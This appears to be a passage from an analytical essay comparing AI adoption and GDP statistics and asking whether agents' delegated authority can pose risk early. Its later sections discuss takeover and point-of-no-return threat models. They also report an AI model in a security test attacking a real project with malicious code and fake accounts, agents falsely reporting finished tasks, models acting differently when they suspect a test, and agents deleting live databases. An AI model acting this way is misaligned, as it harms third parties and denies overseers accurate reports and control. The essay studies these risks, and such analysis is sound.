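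Other surveys give much higher rates of AI use:

| Source | What it counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same, with large firms counting for more | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
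| Spending records | Businesses that paid for an AI product | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Executives in four countries | Firms that actively use AI | Early 2026 | 69% |

The employment-weighted figure comes from Bonney and colleagues, whose unweighted rate for the same months was 18%. The two rates differ so much because most American businesses are tiny. The 41% figure comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). It is based on workers' own answers, so it includes use that their employers may not know about.

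The spending figure is from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Its data come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are probably quicker to buy software than the average business. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argued that the old Census question was too narrow. The jump after the bureau broadened the question suggests that Ramp was largely right.

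The 69% figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Bonney and colleagues also found that use was limited, with 57% of adopting firms using AI in three or fewer business functions.

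Most businesses report that AI has had little effect so far. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's winter 2025–26 supplement, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. The executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

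### Productivity growth is good but not unusual

If agents let people produce more in the same time, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should rise. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that productivity outside farming grew 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020.

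The quarterly figure is volatile, so it is weak evidence of an AI boom. The bureau first estimated it at 3.6%, and growth in a single quarter can reflect a temporary rise in sales. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. The period since 2019 also includes several years in which hardly any companies used agents.

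Comparing industries should be more revealing, because AI suits some work better than others. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) divided US industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, had faster productivity growth than the others. A widening gap in growth would be better evidence of AI's effect, but each group's trend had been fairly steady over time, so AI probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

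*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* is more positive, linking AI to higher productivity and lower use of inputs in its baseline model. The results become less robust when the researchers change their assumption about when AI became widespread. Because the gain depends on this assumption, it is unlikely to be large yet, though it may be real.

### Building data centres and using agents

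Estimates of AI's contribution to growth mostly measure what companies spend on building AI rather than what anyone gains from using it. A data centre adds to GDP while it is under construction, even if its servers later sit idle.

The estimates vary widely because the United States imports much of the equipment. When an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, the $100 million counts towards GDP as investment. If $75 million of it went on foreign parts, statisticians subtract that as imports, leaving $25 million. In TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*, imports make up roughly three-quarters of a data centre's cost, and Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, says that AI investment contributed almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

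The table compares three other estimates. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports figures from Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, measured technology investment broadly. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) covers computers and software but not data centre construction.

| Source | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
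|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | October–December 2025 | 0.75 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |
| Soto and colleagues | January–March 2026 | 1.18 percentage points | 0.73 percentage points |
| Knightley | Year to April–June 2026 | 50.2% of GDP growth | Not comparable |
| Econbrowser | July–September 2026 | About equal to AI-related imports | About zero |

In the most recent quarter, imports offset nearly all of what computers and software added to GDP, so the gross figures could easily mislead someone into concluding that AI was driving the economy. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. In the first estimate for that quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

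AI investment has also displaced other investment. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that data centres are drawing construction workers and other resources away from other projects. The Minneapolis Fed reports that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. If companies would otherwise have built something else, even the net figures overstate what AI added.

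### AI revenue as a share of the economy

AI companies' revenue is a more direct sign of demand, but it is small compared with GDP. *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports corporate earnings of $4.42 trillion, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. Each $100 billion of annual revenue therefore equals about 0.3% of GDP.

Adding up the revenue of several AI companies would exaggerate their share. Suppose a customer pays $20 for an agent, and the agent's maker pays a cloud company $12 to run it. The two companies' combined revenue is $32, although the customer bought only $20 of services.

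*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) avoids this double counting by estimating the value added by the American AI sector instead. Its preliminary figure is about $250 billion for 2025, or 0.8% of GDP. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was expected to reach about $646 billion in 2026, more than twice that figure. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but the comparison suggests that companies are still building mainly for future demand.

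### Why the statistics may lag

GDP counts a service at the price people pay, so it undervalues anything free or sold below cost. If a free AI agent books a trip for someone who would have paid a travel agent $50, and she saves the money, GDP is $50 lower even though she takes the same trip.

Changes in quality are even harder to measure. Suppose a $20 subscription completes 100 tasks a month this year and 200 next year. If statisticians treat this as a halving of the price per task, they record a doubling of real output, but if they treat it as the same subscription at the same price, they record no change.

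Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI production is growing by roughly 2,600% a year, mostly because of better algorithms. This is a useful measure of how much AI the sector can supply, but it greatly overstates the benefit to users, who gain less from each extra AI answer once they have plenty. If a sector with even 0.5% of the economy added value at that pace, it would raise GDP growth by about 13 percentage points a year, and other economic data show no sign of such an increase.

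The accounts also miss some of the investment that companies make in adopting AI. They count software that a company writes for itself as investment. But Brookings argues that they treat other preparation, such as assembling data for a model or developing a library of prompts, as running costs, even though the company may benefit from it for years.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), whom Soto and colleagues cite, call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity understates progress at first and overstates it later. Suppose ten workers produce $1,000 of goods a day. Two of them spend a year reorganising the business around agents, and output falls to $800 a day. Measured productivity drops by 20%, because nobody counts the reorganisation as output. The following year all ten return to production and make $1,200 a day. Measured productivity jumps by 50%, although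 the business is only 20% more productive than at the start.

The J-curve probably explains part of the delay, but it can also be used to excuse any disappointing figure. If it were keeping a large gain out of today's figures, many firms should be in the middle of an expensive reorganisation. The surveys suggest that most are not, since the typical adopting firm uses AI in only a few functions and executives use it for 1.5 hours a week.

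US economic accounts have no product category for AI alone. Highfill and colleagues expect that creating one would take many years, because the government would have to change how it collects data.

### Is integration outpacing the statistics?

Measures of agents start close to zero, so they nearly always grow faster than economic statistics. Monthly downloads of MCP servers rose about 175-fold in roughly a year, while US productivity rose 2.4%. Comparing the two growth rates is not meaningful, because MCP servers had barely existed before then and productivity covers an entire economy.

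A fair comparison would cover the same months, state each percentage's denominator, and measure use rather than installation. GitHub's and the Census Bureau's figures come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Between March and September 2026, the share of GitHub pull requests started by agents rose from 17% to over 40%. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use between 17% and 20% of businesses in surveys from December to early May, and by early October it was 24.6%. Agents' share of pull requests rose by at least 23 percentage points, while the share of businesses using any AI rose by between five and eight.

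In software, agents' activity has grown faster than the official adoption rate. This is partly because the Census Bureau's yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much more existing users delegate, and its survey can miss employees' unapproved use.

Whether output is also outpacing GDP is a separate question. Installing a tool or drafting a program doesn't produce anything a customer can buy, and in software most of the extra code never reaches a release. The weak evidence of productivity gains is what one would expect if agents are producing drafts or doing work that still has to wait for a person.

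If workers in general used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, as the executives do, and were 25% more productive in those hours, output would rise by roughly 0.9%, or 0.3 percentage points a year over three years. BLS's first estimate of yearly productivity growth, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was also 0.3 points below the revised one. A real gain of this size could therefore be impossible to distinguish from an ordinary revision.

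The statistics therefore can't rule out a modest gain from AI, but they are good evidence against a very large one so far. If agents had already raised output by 10% across the economy, executives would have noticed, and industries with high exposure to AI would be growing faster than the rest. Official figures are much more likely to miss something important about delegation. The shop with the $20 agent would appear in the Census survey as one more business using AI, and if it already used a chatbot, its answer wouldn't change.

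The Census Bureau could reduce this gap without waiting for new national accounts. It could ask businesses whether any AI system can change records, send messages or make payments without a person approving each action and, if so, in how many business functions. The bureau can evidently revise its questionnaire quickly, because the new wording was in use by 19 October, after the September 2026 executive order about "Super Intelligence".

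## Whether delegated authority can matter for risk before it shows in GDP

Official statistics miss much of the authority that companies hand to agents, so it matters whether that authority can be dangerous while AI's share of the economy is still small. The main concern is misaligned AI, which pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers think such an AI could do little damage while it has little access to important systems. Others think people could lose control of events before anything unusual appears in GDP.

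### Why limited integration could restrain a misaligned AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for limited integration in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are more concerned with AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, than with its intelligence. In their view, AI becomes dangerous only if its capabilities turn into power, and people can prevent that.

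Organisations hand over decisions slowly when mistakes have serious consequences. In an earlier review, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for this caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool from the health software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on doctors spotting the sepsis first.

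AI systems also have to show that they can be trusted before people give them more access. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory.

People can also limit or revoke access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend least privilege, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designs that make actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect reviewers would come to approve actions without checking them.

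Testing, regulation and the slow reorganisation of work all delay AI's effect on GDP. If they also keep AI out of positions where it could do great harm, a small effect on GDP is reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply this reasoning to every risk. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The journalist Derek Thompson admires their account of the economy but doubts their conclusions about risk. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They rely instead on better defences against misuse.

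The original essay also excludes military AI, and it accepts that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data. Low average use of AI therefore isn't enough to make the world safe, even by the essay's own account.

### A point of no return before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues against using economic growth as a warning sign in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be a single event or a long period in which they gradually lose influence.

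AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but each might require different abilities and take a different amount of time. Growth gives a warning only if

G + g < P + p

where G is the date when AI capable of speeding up growth exists, g is the time it takes to spread, P is the date when AI capable of causing a point of no return exists, and p is the time it takes to do so.

Suppose AI that could double economic growth exists in year 0 but takes eight years to spread. AI that could take control of a government exists from year 3 and takes two years to reach the point of no return. That point comes in year 5, three years before growth accelerates. If the first technology took only two years to spread, growth would accelerate in year 2, three years before the point of no return.

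Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come too late:

- Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that costs less than they do, but a political faction might happily pay $1 million a day for one excellent strategist.
- New products and factories take years to build, while some wars and political takeovers are quick.
- A misaligned AI might only have to persuade people in power to ignore those who want more safeguards.
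- Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market, so that it adds little to growth.

Kokotajlo also cites a historical precedent, in which European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700 and that national figures would be a better guide than world ones. Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries is the better measure, but thought most of his argument still held.

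Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, was unconvinced and expects growth to accelerate before any point of no return. According to a later note by Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy before much better versions exist.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that his arguments are not conclusive and that growth could come first. His scenarios show that normal GDP figures don't rule out serious danger, but uncertainty about the two delays doesn't make it more likely that the danger comes first. The order depends on how hard it is for AI to gain political or military control, and there is no close historical parallel.

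*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, argues that the boldest adopters matter more than the average. Hospitals may be slow to buy sepsis software, but 76% of doctors in a study the reply cites used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This is good evidence that AI can spread without institutional approval, but weaker evidence of delegated authority, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still decides on the treatment.

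### Losing influence while GDP rises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could be dangerous without a takeover, because institutions would have less reason to serve people if AI did most of the work. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff the police and buy things. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour.

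Each step in delegating authority to AI could look sensible to the people taking it. A company that reviews its AI's decisions might lose business to one that doesn't. A government that raised most of its money from taxes on AI profits might need its citizens less, as some oil states already do. Citizens could still vote, but officials might depend on AI to draft and explain laws.

In this scenario, GDP would fail as a warning because it could rise throughout, and that growth would look like success even as people lost influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending.

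Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to shift towards controlling AI, partly because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. They take seriously systemic harms such as inequality and concentrated power, but doubt these would threaten human survival. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

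Today's evidence matches only the beginning of the process. At the software company where human review of code declined, engineers had a target to produce more, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. But nearly all US businesses report that AI has not changed their employment, so institutions still depend heavily on human work.

### Average use or the largest grant of authority?

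The average authority given to agents can hide a single agent that could cause serious harm. Suppose 9,999 companies let agents read documents, and one lets an agent delete the records of a national payment system. On average, the companies' agents have almost no authority, but the risk to payments depends entirely on that one agent. Knight Capital's router showed that a single automated system can do great damage.

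Accidental deletions of live data follow the same pattern. In the case Mallett reported, one coding agent with sufficient access wiped a company's database. Intelligibberish's *The Accountability Gap* (2026), a blog post, describes a similar accident at Amazon, where the company's coding tool Kiro deleted a production environment. According to the blog's summary of Amazon's response, the tool asked for permission, and the employee who granted it had unusually broad permissions. The amount of AI that Amazon used elsewhere would have made little difference to the damage.

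These were accidents, and neither shows that an AI wanted to cause harm or gain power. The damage stayed within one company's systems. The two cases support the claim that the largest grant of authority limits how bad an accident can be, but they don't show that anyone has given an agent enough authority to cause a catastrophe.

Many small grants of authority can also add up to a large risk if they go to the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each let an agent move up to $1 million a day, and each agent has a 1% chance each day of sending the full amount to the wrong place. If the agents fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day and lose $10 million in total. If they all run on one model and fail together on 1% of days, the average daily loss is still $10 million, but they lose $1 billion on each day they fail. A useful count would record which model each agent runs on as well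 as what it may do.

Both sides agree that the largest grants of authority to AI matter for risk. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others jointly state that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.

### Does somebody have to grant access?

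A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute is evidence that some models will try to exceed the access people give them. Even a careful register of the access people grant might therefore not show the limits of what AI could do.

The UK's AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times, using several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that in ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

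The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model needed no special permission to propose the change, since anyone can do so on a public project, but the maintainer had to agree before the change could be accepted. The incident therefore supports the critics' view that an AI may seek access nobody gave it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that controls outside the model are valuable.

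This case comes closest to misalignment of those here, because the model deceived people its operators had never asked it to target. In a follow-up published in October, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The warning did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but wrote more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they treat a situation as real.

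The failure rate of ten in 122 runs comes from a hacking exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so it doesn't measure how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The attacks may have been attempts to complete the task, so the test also doesn't show that the model was seeking lasting power.

An agent can also gain access through somebody's mistake. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude had open internet access during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Claude was told it had no access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A register of intended permissions would have omitted this access in all four cases.

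Outsiders can take over access that a company has given to its own AI. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The AI tool's importance is disputed. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is more a warning about the access companies give their AI than about what attackers can do with AI. But the tool may not have been essential, even if it was new, because the thieves might have found another way in.

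The Binance theft shows that even an obedient tool can be dangerous if someone else gains control of it. People misused the tool, so the theft is not evidence that an AI will steal money on its own initiative. Like Knight Capital's losses, the theft would not appear in GDP.

### Can people revoke access in time?

Revoking an agent's access prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem, decides to act and cuts the agent off before the damage becomes permanent. California took six days to ban Waymo's cars from its freeways, which was soon enough because the cars had not hit anything. A six-day response could not have stopped the coding agent that wiped a database in nine seconds.

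An agent can act faster than its supervisor notices. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in realistic settings, describes several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A supervisor who relied on those reports would have seen no reason to intervene. Even AISI, whose job is to test dangerous models, had to search about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. It is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests.

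Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that well-designed safeguards don't depend on how quickly people react. A company can keep a backup that the agent has no permission to delete, and a payment system can automatically block transfers above a limit. These measures would make many accidents recoverable. They work less well against irreversible harm, such as the release of confidential files.

Revoking an agent's authority also becomes harder as a company comes to depend on the agent. A shop can switch off an agent it bought last week, but a company that has dismissed the staff who did the work might have to stop trading if it did the same. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor for now, because most companies use AI lightly enough to manage without it. But revoking authority could become harder even if the permissions on record stay the same.

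There is now little dispute that agents can work for long periods without help. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working nearly autonomously for very long periods on certain tasks. If Anthropic is right about a deployment overhang, companies' reluctance to grant permission already partly holds agents back, and companies can grant more permission faster than they can rebuild their operations.

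### AI companies' use of their own models

An AI company can give a new model access to its research and code before selling it. The AI Futures Project argues that the usual obstacles to adoption barely apply inside the company, because the staff are experts, few rules restrict them, and they can start using a model as soon as it works. The group expects this use to speed up AI research until models far exceed human abilities.

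GDP is an especially poor guide to this kind of authority. Suppose a company lets a model change the code that trains its successor. No customer pays for the change, and GDP would at most include part of the company's spending on research or software. But if the model introduced a hidden flaw, it could affect every later user of the successor. The company's customer numbers and sales would show nothing unusual until the successor's release.

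Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would resemble Kokotajlo's scenario in which AI is too valuable or dangerous to sell.

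OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The Axios report is strong evidence that AI companies have more capable models than their public products suggest. It is much weaker evidence about how much authority those models have, because a weaker model with access to the training code could change far more than a powerful one in an isolated test, which may be able to change nothing. Employees' fears also don't show what a model would do with more freedom. At Google DeepMind, for example, people are still involved in most code changes, although AI writes most of the code.

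Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that faster research inside a laboratory would produce superintelligence. They argue in their guide that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that has redesigned itself still needs money, equipment and people's cooperation to act in the world. But they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. In the joint statement, both sides agree that rapid gains in ability would be dangerous if they happened in secret.

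Internal use is therefore the hardest case for the limited-integration argument. It puts a model close to valuable things, including its own code and its successor's training, before customers or regulators can test it, although it doesn't remove the need for access to the outside world.

### Measurements that could change minds

Better scores on tests of ability should not settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if models improve quickly, so they wouldn't treat a breakthrough as evidence against them. Both sides said in their joint statement that they were still developing measures to tell their two futures apart. Measures of authority could help, because the two sides should expect different results:

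| What to measure | Result that would favour limited integration | Result that would favour its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions that agents can take in critical systems without approval | Stays near zero as models improve | Rises soon after each new generation of models |
| Attempts by deployed agents to gain access nobody gave them | Rare, and outside controls stop nearly all of them | Common, or often successful |
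| Time needed to cut off an agent in an unannounced drill | Shorter than the time the agent needs to do permanent damage | Longer, or nobody notices the problem |
| Changes to AI companies' research and training code that no person reviewed | Few, and none to safety controls | Many, including changes to successors' training |
| Spending and major company decisions without human supervision | Small, and people can easily take them back | Growing, while companies lose the staff who could take over |

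The results would have to come from ordinary deployments as well as tests. Even if AISI's exercise had gone perfectly, it would have provided little evidence about agents in banks, and a bad result in a hacking test doesn't show that the same model misbehaves when it handles invoices.

If GDP growth in the most advanced countries accelerated sharply while people still approved nearly every consequential action, Christiano's expectation that growth comes first would become much more plausible. Slow growth would be weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because growth would also be slow if AI were less useful than he expects.

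AI companies have the records needed to fill in the row on research and training code, and could publish the figures without revealing how their models work. They could report how many internal agents can change training code, how many can access the files that contain a model, and what share of those agents' actions a person reviews before they take effect.
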